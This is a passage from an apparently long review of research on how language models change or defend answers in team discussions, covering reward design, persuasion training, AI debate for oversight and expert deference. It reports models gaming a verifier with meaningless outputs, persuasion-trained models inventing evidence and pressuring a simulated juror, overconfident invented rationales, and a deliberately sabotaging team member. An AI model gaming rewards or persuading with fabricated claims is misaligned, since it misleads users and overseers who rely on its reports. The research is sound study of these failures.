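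Final accuracy rose, but acceptance fell by more than 30 points in both models, so they may only have become more stubborn. Multiplying the odds of resisting a wrong challenge by the odds of accepting a right one tests this. The product is 1 for a model that changes its answer equally often in both cases. For example, a model that resists 90% of wrong challenges and accepts 10% of right ones gets 9 × 1/9 = 1. The product rose from 6.0 to 9.1 for Qwen and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma, so both models became better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, as well as much less willing to change their answers. If Qwen had resisted wrong challenges at its new rate but its product had stayed at 6.0, it would have accepted about 43% of right challenges instead of 53%.

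Rewarding the models for a single correct answer, with no challenge, improved their initial answers but not their reactions to a challenge. Qwen gave up a right answer on 10.3% of all questions before training, 13.9% after training for accuracy alone and 1.0% after the full method. The rate was 14% when training included the whole exchange but rewarded only the initial answer, and 2.9% when Qwen had to judge the challenge but got no reward for judging it correctly. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewarding the answer that follows the challenge.

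Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that rewarding corrections could encourage deliberate mistakes. To encourage models to find answers that nobody has proposed, they give a reward of 2 for a right final answer when the initial answer and the challenge were both wrong. A model that makes a deliberate mistake can then receive at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. A model that is right throughout also receives 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, so the deliberate mistake brings no advantage.

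### Paying for improvement

Other rewards depend on how much an answer improves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model that answers twice, with no teammate. The second answer gets a bonus of α times the change in score, so a correction adds α and a new mistake subtracts α. This leaves the switching point where it should be. But the paper recommends an α above 1. If each correct answer also adds 1, being right twice gives a total reward of 2, while correcting a deliberate mistake gives 1 + α, which is larger. Training would then encourage deliberate mistakes if it credited the first answer with the later bonus.

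*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) objects to rewarding only the change in score, because an agent then earns nothing for keeping a right answer. The agent still has a reason to keep it, since switching to a wrong one would earn −1. A larger problem is that when rewards are added up over several rounds, the total equals the final score minus the initial one, so a right initial answer lowers it. The paper instead averages the change with the new score, so keeping a right answer earns ½ and correcting a wrong one earns 1. If every round counts, including the initial answer, being right early also raises the total.

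### MAPoRL: paying to persuade and be persuaded

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained several models together and added rewards for useful changes of mind. They argue that a model trained with a fixed, unhelpful teammate may learn not to contribute. In a simplified game, each of two players either offers a partial idea, worth 0.4 now, or gives its safest answer, worth 0.6. If both offer ideas, each earns 1 in the next round; otherwise each can earn only 0.6. Over both rounds, offering an idea earns at least as much as playing safe only if the other player offers one at least half the time. Two players who learn together can reach that rate, but a model trained with a fixed teammate who seldom contributes would learn to play safe.

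The main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on grade-school math and on judging whether a statement follows from a passage. A second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that each answer was right, and its judgments were correct 91% to 92% of the time. The reward that the paper puts forward depends on what happens after a reply. With no discounting of later turns, a reply on the first of three turns earns

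(its own score + the team's average next turn + the team's average on the last turn)/3

A right reply that scores 1 and leads to team averages of 0.5 and 1 therefore earns 0.83.

Park and colleagues then tried four extra rewards, each with a matching penalty for the reverse change. They set one reward at a time to 2 in two-turn discussions. The table shows the share of changes from wrong to right minus the share from right to wrong, in percentage points. The first two rows cover changes in the model's own answer, and the last two cover changes in its teammates' majority answer.

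| Payment for | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the right answer when most teammates have it | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| Reaching the right answer when most teammates are wrong | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Teammates becoming right after the model gave a right answer | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Teammates becoming right after the model gave a wrong answer | −2.3 | −2.0 |

These figures are recalculated from the paper's data, because its column headings appear to be swapped and one entry seems to have a misplaced decimal point. The paper reports that paying models to persuade teammates of right answers didn't help. With the headings corrected, it helped by a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. (A reward for winning the argument regardless of truth would be a different matter.)

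Only the reward for joining a right majority made much difference, and the gain came from the matching penalty. Models abandoned right answers that most teammates shared in 2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%. When this reward was used alone, models gave in to wrong majorities slightly less often (5.2% of cases against 5.6%) and also adopted right answers from majorities slightly less often. This was unexpected, because the reward used alone resembles the one-way bonus. It adds 2 for following a right majority and no extra penalty for following a wrong one, which should have made models too easy to persuade.

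Training the models together had a clearer effect than the extra rewards. On the math questions, untrained teams fell from 67.7% to 64% after three turns, while teams trained only on the passage task rose from 67.7% to 72%. Training on either task barely changed the models' accuracy on that task when they worked alone, so the gain came from how they used the discussion, or perhaps from having another attempt. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,280 successful discussions lowered second-turn accuracy by 11 points.

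The models also learned to exploit the verifier with outputs such as very short answers, repeated words and, on the passage task, meaningless text, so the researchers added penalties for these. Trivia is less prone to this problem because a program with the correct answers can replace the verifier.

### Paying for good habits

A developer could also reward a habit that should lead to right answers, such as knowing whom to trust. Zhou and colleagues added a reward for naming the reliable peer to the outcome reward. When a single prompt contained both the peers' history and the current question, the extra reward lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's math accuracy from 73% to 62%. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers instead of the history.

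They fixed this by splitting the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and names a peer, then answers the question using its own summary of the history. Accuracy rose to 81%, or to 100% when the peers also showed their reasoning. But one peer was always right, so the model could get a perfect score just by finding and copying that peer. Gemini 3 Flash used the same two steps without this training, and it lost more than 40 points when the researchers made the reliable peer wrong.

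*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which bonuses for good behavior kept raising the total reward while accuracy fell. Its remedy is to give such bonuses only when the answer is correct. That would stop a model from earning them with wrong answers, but a bonus for accepting a correction would still be the one-way kind that makes models switch too readily, even if the final answer had to be right.

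### Paying for useful information

An outcome reward gives little indication of which messages helped. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, designed a task in which a program can value each one. Two to four copies of a model choose the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1, and the highest total wins, but each copy sees only part of the table. From what a copy has seen and heard, the program calculates the probability, P, that the correct option is best. The value of sharing a rating is

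the sum over listeners of log₂(P after/P before)

If a rating raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, sharing it is worth 2 bits, one for each listener. Repeating something everyone knows is worth nothing. A request is worth what a truthful reply would add, even if no reply comes. A rating earns a positive reward only if it is correct and the speaker has seen or heard it. Invented ratings carry a penalty.

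The reward for choosing an option is the probability, given what the copy knows, that the option is best. The reward stays the same even if another option turns out to be better, so it favors justified choices over lucky ones.

Chen and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven other tasks. The information rewards beat a reward for the team's result alone by an average of 3 to 3.6 points per task. Most of these tasks require members to combine information or divide up work. On BenchForm, which tests answers under peer influence, the gains over the untrained models were only 3.3, 1.5 and 0.6 points. A method that adds revision steps without training did better on that test for all three models.

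These rewards would be hard to use directly for trivia, because nobody can calculate how much a half-remembered clue should raise the probability that the answer is Martin Peters. The researchers could make that calculation in their own task because it had a rating table, and they acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to value information.

### Penalizing dependence on advice

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) combines a reward for task success with a penalty for being swayed. In one example, a group sees four cards marked U, S, 8 and 9 and must test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. They should turn over U and 9. A partner suggests turning over 8, which is useless because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number.

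During training, the program calculates how likely the model's reply is under the normal prompt and under a prompt warning that the partner's suggestion will definitely not help. The larger the difference, the larger the penalty. Both prompts include the suggestion, so the model can avoid the penalty by judging the suggestion's content and disregarding the warning. It can also avoid the penalty by ignoring all suggestions, which only the task reward discourages.

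In the researchers' theory, a stronger penalty is always better, provided the model still learns the task. In their experiments, a weight of 0.2 worked best, while 0.01 was too weak and 1.0 made the model prioritize consistency over success. With the penalty, Llama-3-8B scored 88% on the card task, compared with 81% with ordinary reinforcement learning. These scores don't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so the improvement could have come entirely from resisting bad advice.

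### Individual or team rewards?

A model rewarded only for its own answers has an incentive to learn from teammates but little incentive to help them. A team reward encourages both, but makes it harder for each model to learn which of its choices mattered. Suppose three models vote on yes-or-no questions and each receives a reward of 1 if the majority is right. If two of them are each right 60% of the time, independently, they will agree on 52% of questions. On those questions, the third model's vote can't change the result, so it can't learn from the reward whether to keep its answer.

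Sharing credit equally among teammates is a bigger problem in long discussions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that it gives a decisive message the same weight as routine chatter. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that a shared reward can also encourage members to leave the work to others. Its method credits each member with the difference between the team's result and the result without that member. This often helped pairs of models on math problems, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

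*COSAC* (2026) tested individual credit with four very small models that answered in turn. When the team earned its reward by agreeing on the right answer, individual credit raised the final reward from 0.84 to 0.91. When the reward depended on each member's own correctness, the baseline scored slightly higher, but within the margin of error. That makes sense, because that reward already shows who was right. However, the test used only ten science questions.

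A team reward should depend on correctness as well as agreement. Nath and Krishnaswamy found in early experiments that rewarding consensus often made answers less correct.

Park and colleagues define three rewards that range from individual to shared. The first counts only a model's current answer, the second adds that model's later answers, and the third, used in the formula above, adds the whole team's later answers. They don't compare the three in their experiments, and in their training details they mention the one based on a model's own later answers. Their teams may therefore have improved through individual rewards, with each model learning to use what its teammates had written.

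## How can a model be taught to argue well for its own answer?

The final-answer rewards covered so far mostly train a model to consider its teammates' answers, but a team also needs members who present their own answers well. If a teammate sounds equally sure of every answer, the others can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it hedges, the team may reject a right answer. A good advocate argues for its answer about as strongly as the answer deserves.

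Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tried to train this in *LACIE* (2024), a few months before they published Persuasion-Balanced Training. Their method covers explicit confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", and implicit confidence, such as an authoritative tone or extra detail. Untrained models often get implicit confidence wrong. Some back up a guess about a film with an invented memory of seeing it in a theater.

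### Training a speaker with a listener in mind

In LACIE, Mistral-7B plays the speaker and writes ten replies to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Another copy of Mistral-7B plays the listener and estimates how likely it would be to accept each reply. The researchers tell the listener to ignore its own knowledge, but it does this poorly, so a program also replaces the answer in each reply with a placeholder. The listener then has to judge each reply by how it sounds. It counts as accepting a reply if its estimate is above 0.66, the median in the training data.

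This gives four cases, which the researchers rank as follows:

| Speaker's answer | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Best |
| Wrong | Rejects | Best (tied) |
| Right | Rejects | Third |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

Two replies to the same question can form a preference pair if they have different ranks. The researchers trained the speaker on about 14,000 such pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. On the Bentley question, the right answer, "1931", would rank higher when stated confidently, and the wrong answer, "1998", would rank higher when stated hesitantly. A hesitant "1998" would also rank above a hesitant "1931", because the ranking puts a rejected wrong answer above a rejected right one. The researchers acknowledge that they favored calibration over correctness.

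The ranking also makes the speaker cautious. Suppose the four cases, from top to bottom, were worth 1, 1, 0 and −1 points, and the speaker's answer is right with probability p. Sounding sure would earn p − (1 − p) on average, and sounding unsure would earn 1 − p, so sounding sure would pay only if p were above two thirds. (LACIE uses only the order of the cases, so it doesn't fix an exact threshold.)

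The researchers measured how often the listener gave a right answer a higher chance of acceptance than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Training raised this rate from 54% to 74% for Mistral-7B, from 57% to 72% for Llama 3 8B and from 53% to 80% for Llama 3 70B. The same models reached only 58%, 63% and 65% when they were trained to prefer right answers without a listener.

Five people then judged the answers Mistral-7B gave to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The researchers presented the task as a trivia game and the answers as a teammate's. They excluded answers to questions the person already knew, which left 79 from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

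| | Original | Trained with LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. This is encouraging, because the speaker had trained only with a simulated listener. But the people had no answers of their own, so the test doesn't show that a speaker that expresses its confidence better would persuade someone to give up a wrong answer.

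Some of the newly rejected replies may have contained no answer. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the share that Mistral-7B left unanswered rose from under 1% to 25%, and for both Llama models it rose from about 13% to at least 33%. Every training example contained an answer, so the models didn't learn to decline by copying the examples. Declining was mostly reasonable, since the original model had done much worse on the questions that the trained one declined. But when asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the original model correctly said "Upside Down", while the trained one said it wasn't familiar with her work.

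The chat versions of the Llama models, which their developer had already tuned for conversation, changed less. After training, they declined at most 9% of questions, and the share of accepted answers that were right rose by only 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 3 for the larger.

LACIE also doesn't check whether the supporting details are true. A reply still gets the top rank if an invented memory helps persuade the listener to accept a right answer. One trained reply gave December as the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers note that people may not enjoy working with a teammate that answers this way.

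### What happens when only winning counts?

If the ranking ignored whether the answer was right, an accepted reply would always rank above a rejected one, and the speaker would learn to sound sure every time. The harm from this depends on how often persuasion gets a wrong answer accepted.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured this with 888 quiz takers, who each answered ten two-option questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. The table shows the quiz takers' accuracy.

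| Partner | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

Quiz takers who worked alone scored 70.2%, so Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. If people kept reacting this way, Claude would have to argue for the right answer at least 55% of the time for its advice to help them. The figure for the human persuaders is 50%. In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one, so it would have to argue for the right answer about 68% of the time.

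Quiz takers became more careful with Claude over time. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, but this gap shrank by about a point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it also followed Claude less afterwards (60.5% of the time, against 72.6% for the others). These people may have been more skeptical to begin with, but the same comparison showed no such difference for human persuaders.

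Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders. Of the language features that Liu and colleagues tested, only words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", clearly helped to explain Claude's 8-point advantage, and they accounted for about 1.5 points of it. This evidence is only correlational, and it contrasts with Hussain and Nielbo's finding that a claim of absolute certainty made teammates less persuasive to language models.

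Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no special training for this task. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues trained persuader models only to win, which raised their success rate from about 24% to over 93%.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines how such training affects honesty, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. A model playing the prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence and writes three messages to another model, which plays a juror and reports how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor's reward is almost entirely the rise in that probability.

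When the juror started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in two tasks they hadn't trained on, promoting house viewings and giving nutrition advice. Larger rises were associated with logical arguments, but also with invented and distorted evidence, and the reward did not distinguish among them.

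The models didn't always seem to recognize when they were inventing claims, and they got worse at it as training went on. Wei and colleagues therefore trained them to spot invented claims. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but they still used about as many dishonest or coercive methods as before.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of improper method worked better and cut their use by more than half. It also limited the gain in persuasion, as Qwen3-4B's effect on the juror grew by 27%, compared with 76% under the plain reward and a simpler prompt. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini improved both honesty and persuasion. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced false or distorted evidence, although such evidence is the bigger danger in a trivia discussion.

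A milder form of training produced a smaller effect in the same direction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using a reward model for persuasiveness made chat models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Learning only to persuade may also make a model worse at holding its own position. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports on Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on conversations in which the assistant was always the persuader and almost never refused a request. When another model asked for its money, it gave away 83.5%, up from 12.4% before fine-tuning. Haggling differs from disagreeing over facts, but this resembles the harm that one-sided training does to listeners.

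### Does hearing both sides favor the truth?

Rewarding persuasion may be safe if someone argues for each side, because each side's opponent has an incentive to expose false claims, and refuting a lie may be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers have studied this kind of debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story but could see which quotations a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%. When the judges instead heard from a single "consultant" model, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, humans were right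 78% of the time and models 54%. Without any help, humans were right 60% of the time and models 48%.

The researchers made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with a single consultant.

Khan and colleagues explain the first result with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each debater gets one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. If the first is higher by d, and a model debates a copy of itself, the right side should win with probability

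1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

If a debater's rating is 100 points higher when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, the judge is correct 64% of the time. A 200-point gap raises this to 76%. More persuasive debaters gained more rating points when they had the right answer, so the gap grew. Equal gains on both sides would have left the gap, and therefore the judge's accuracy, unchanged. Among consultants, selecting for persuasiveness helped the wrong side more.

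Later experiments mostly support debate for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one consultant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific topics. Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after a consultation. The debate group happened to start lower, so the final gap of 9 points is a fairer measure of the benefit than the debate group's rise.

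The results for model judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, when the researchers had not planted any beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after a debate, but that of the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a coding or logic problem, a second criticize the solution and a weaker judge decide whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In the other two, it was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked less itself once it had a criticism to summarize. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

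### Why a team is different

In Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge had no answer to defend, and one of the two debaters always argued for the right one. In a trivia team, the members who argue also decide, and sometimes none of them has the right answer. They also have no verified quotations to back up their memories of who bought Bentley. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work less well without such evidence, because the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which it is true. When one person consults one model, the conversation resembles the consultancy setup in their study, where more persuasive models did harm.

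*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue best for positions they hold. This favors the correct answer if their beliefs are usually right. But when two teammates disagree and each believes its own answer, both have this advantage, including the one that is wrong.

After the debates, Carro and colleagues had groups of model judges discuss the question. In groups of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges with a minority view changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% against 18% in groups of three, and 17% against 9% in groups of seven). In groups that mixed different models, they changed it less often when they were right (19% against 26% in groups of three, and 11% against 28% in groups of seven). The effect of mixing models was statistically clear only in the larger groups. The researchers had used prompts to plant true or false beliefs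 in the judges, so real disagreements may go differently.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models look for the exact point on which they disagree, and each can then adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after these discussions, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates.

This is closer to a team, but it introduces what the researchers call an agreement trap, in which the model with the right answer gives it up and the judge sees two experts agree on a wrong one. They argue that good calibration keeps this rare, but that requires a model's confidence to track whether its answer is right. Their formula instead compares the model's confidence in the right answer with whether it chose that answer, so a model that is completely sure of a wrong answer gets a perfect calibration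 score.

### What should the reward contain?

The reward for a model that argues for its answer can use the same comparison as the switching rule. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability p, and a teammate who isn't persuaded would be right with probability t. If the model gets a reward of 1 when the teammate's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, persuading the teammate changes the expected reward from t to p, so persuasion raises the expected reward only if p is greater than t. If the model were instead rewarded for winning the argument, persuasion would raise its reward even when p is less than t, and the model would have no reason to hold back a doubtful answer.

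If a model is rewarded for the correctness of its teammate's final answer, it loses reward when it persuades the teammate to accept a wrong one. This incentive may be too weak to teach much by itself, since Park and colleagues' extra rewards for correcting teammates made almost no difference in MAPoRL.

The speaker usually doesn't know t, so it can't work out how strongly to argue. It can instead report p and let the teammate compare the two. A reward can encourage honest reporting by subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A speaker that is right 70% of the time loses 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it says 100%. LACIE teaches models to convey confidence less precisely, through tone, and its human test suggests that people can use that signal.

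Neither part of this reward would stop a speaker from defending a right answer with invented facts. Preventing that requires a separate check on the reasons, especially since people may trust an answer because of its explanation. Trivia makes it easy to check answers but not explanations, and false evidence was the harder kind of misconduct to remove in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

The listener must also learn to use the speaker's confidence. The balanced model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined showed no clear response to a confident tone, so it might not respond to the confidence of a speaker trained with LACIE either. It could learn to do so by training on conversations with well-calibrated speakers, whose confidence indicates how likely they are to be right.

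## Do models trained this way make better teams?

In a real discussion both members argue and both can change their minds, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-70B discuss 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They tested four versions of the larger model: untrained, accept-only, resist-only and balanced. The smaller model was always untrained. The prompt didn't tell the models how to persuade each other or handle disagreements. As in the training conversations, the models first answered separately, then talked until they agreed or reached four turns.

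### Why the first speaker gives way first

When both models are easy to persuade, the team tends to end up with the second speaker's answer, because the first speaker is the first to respond to a rival answer. Suppose the larger model correctly says that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931, and the smaller one then says 1998. If the larger model switches to 1998 on its next turn, the two models agree, the discussion ends and the team is wrong. If the smaller model had spoken first and then switched to the larger model's answer, the team would have been right.

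This is what happened with two untrained models. Their accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the larger model spoke first. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues express this order effect as a share of the gap between the two untrained models' accuracies before discussion. On their scale, 0% means that the team keeps the larger model's accuracy, and 100% means that it falls all the way to the smaller model's. The effect was 82.1% for the untrained pair, 50.8% with the accept-only model and 17.8% with the balanced one. (The last figure is a 2.1-point drop from the larger model's solo accuracy when it speaks first, while the other two compare the two speaking orders.)

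An effect of 82.1% is close to what blind copying would produce. Suppose the first speaker adopts the other's answer in a share y of disagreements, regardless of who is right, and the second speaker does so in the rest. Swapping the speaking order then changes the team's accuracy by 2y − 1 times the gap between the models' solo accuracies, so an 82.1% effect corresponds to y = 91%. Under this rule, the team's average accuracy over both orders is halfway between the two solo accuracies. Moving y toward 50% would shrink the order effect without raising that average. To raise it, the team has to choose the better answer more often than the worse one.

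Balanced training raised the average from 71.7% to about 74%. The resist-only version was a poor teammate whichever model went first. It had become less accurate than the smaller model and lowered that model's accuracy, because it always disagreed and sometimes refused to answer.

### Was the team better than its larger member?

In the "Are you sure?" test, which also used 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the larger model scored 73.1% before any challenge, so a team score of 74% would be a gain of only about one point.

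The team results suggest that training may have produced no gain. If the untrained pair's accuracy averages 71.7% across the two speaking orders and differs by 8.7 points between them, it is about 76% in one order and 67% in the other. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that in the better order, the larger model brought the smaller one up to its own level, which would put the larger model's solo accuracy near 76%. On that reading, the team with the balanced model did about two points worse than the larger model would have done alone. A developer who always let the smaller model speak first would have done slightly better with two untrained models than with the balanced team.

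Balanced training is still useful in practice because the developer no longer has to know which model is stronger. This matters most when the models are strong in different subjects, such as opera and football, because no single speaking order would suit every question.

The experiment doesn't show that the balanced model became a better judge of its teammate's answers. When these two models disagree and one is right, it is usually the larger one, and its untrained partner was still easy to persuade, so a larger model that simply kept its own answers would have produced much the same result. The resist-only version might have done this if it had kept answering questions.

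The researchers also read 20 conversations between the balanced model and its partner. The balanced model used repetition as a tactic in 11 of them, and both models often claimed high confidence. When asked to name the landlord of the pub in the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, the smaller model said Denzil. The balanced model replied that Denzil was wrong and that it was 100% confident the answer was Mike. In another conversation, the smaller model accepted that Steve Cram was the first man to run 1,500 meters in under three and a half minutes, then claimed that it had been the one that was right about Cram.

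### The same test on reasoning questions

The researchers repeated the experiment on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They had trained the balanced model only on trivia. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show the average of the two members.

| Speaking order | Larger model before discussion | Both models before | Both models after |
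|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, then untrained 70B | 74.5 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Untrained 70B, then 8B | 73.2 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| 8B, then balanced 70B | 73.2 | 70.7 | 77.7 |
| Balanced 70B, then 8B | 74.5 | 71.3 | 78.5 |

The difference between the two orders fell from 5.3 points to 0.8, so this benefit carried over to a new kind of question. Teams with the balanced model also beat the larger model's initial accuracy by 4 to 4.5 points. But the untrained pair did equally well in its better order, so balanced training again improved the worse order without raising the best score.

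Some of the improvement may come from repeated attempts at the question rather than from teamwork, because the prompts asked each model to reason step by step on every turn. Letting the larger model reconsider alone would show how much the extra attempts helped.

### What if the team knows who the expert is?

Nobody told the two Llama models which of them was stronger, but Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams that had this information. They used three exercises from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates, and the information that all members have in common points to the wrong ranking.

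The researchers created an expert by giving one team member the specialists' reasoning or the hidden facts about the candidates. Each team had four members, drawn from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. They answered alone, discussed the problem for four rounds in a random speaking order, and then voted. The score is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position, so lower is better.

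| Task | Expert alone | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts together did about as well as one, so the drop in performance comes from adding members who know less, not from discussion itself. Naming the expert made no clear difference on the two survival tasks and helped somewhat on the third, even though the prompt told the team to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid compromises. The models had good reason to defer but still gave the expert too little weight, much like the students in Yaniv's study of advice.

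Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is the hardest. The last column gives the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly when working alone, which is what a team would score if it always followed a member who was right.

| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
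|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| HLE | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Teams that didn't know who the expert was fell short of the last column of the table by up to 41.1%. The paper's summary misreports this figure as the shortfall from the best member in teams that did know. When the expert was named, the shortfall from the last column was 4% to 24%, and the team beat its best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

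Beating the best single model means less here because the researchers used the correct answers to name a separate expert for each question, which is information no single model has. The teams should therefore be judged against the last column. They fell far short of it on HLE but nearly reached it on SimpleQA, the closest of the five benchmarks to trivia. The SimpleQA prompt told members that the expert's answer was known to be correct, so the models could evidently defer on short factual questions when the instruction was blunt enough.

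### Compromise and sabotage

To find out what went wrong in the ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in 30 conversations per task. It recorded whether non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a compromise, and whether experts held their position or accommodated the group. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

In the Moon task, teams had a smaller shortfall when members deferred more (a correlation of −0.44) and a larger one when members compromised more (0.55) or experts accommodated the group more (0.58). The pattern was stronger in Student Body President and not statistically clear in Lost at Sea. In one Moon conversation, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side in spacesuits with their own temperature control. A teammate called these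 valid points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

These correlations are partly built into the task. The expert's ranking is close to the correct one, so most moves away from it add errors, whatever the motive. Trivia also leaves less room for compromise, because no answer lies halfway between Denzil and Mike. A trivia team would be more likely to fail by outvoting its expert.

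Compromise may help protect a team from a hostile member. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse, the scores barely changed. They suggest that averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's knowledge. This is plausible, but they ran each condition only three times and didn't test whether teams that deferred more would suffer more. The saboteur also had no claim to expertise. A team trained to follow whoever is called the expert would be at greater risk if a saboteur got that title.

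*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) compared flat teams, which decided by majority vote, with hierarchical teams, in which a leader gave instructions and could overrule the others. All members of a team were copies of the same small model, so deferring to the leader meant deferring to rank rather than knowledge. Flat teams scored higher in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. On StrategyQA, for example, Llama teams scored 67% when flat and 51% when hierarchical. The paper reports an average advantage of 5.3 points, though its accuracy table implies about 8, and the difference was statistically clear on only two of the four tasks.

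Letting one of several equally good members decide wastes the others' answers, so this result fits the switching rule. But it is only weak evidence about deference, because the leaders also told each member how to approach the question, and those instructions may have caused some of the harm.

### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

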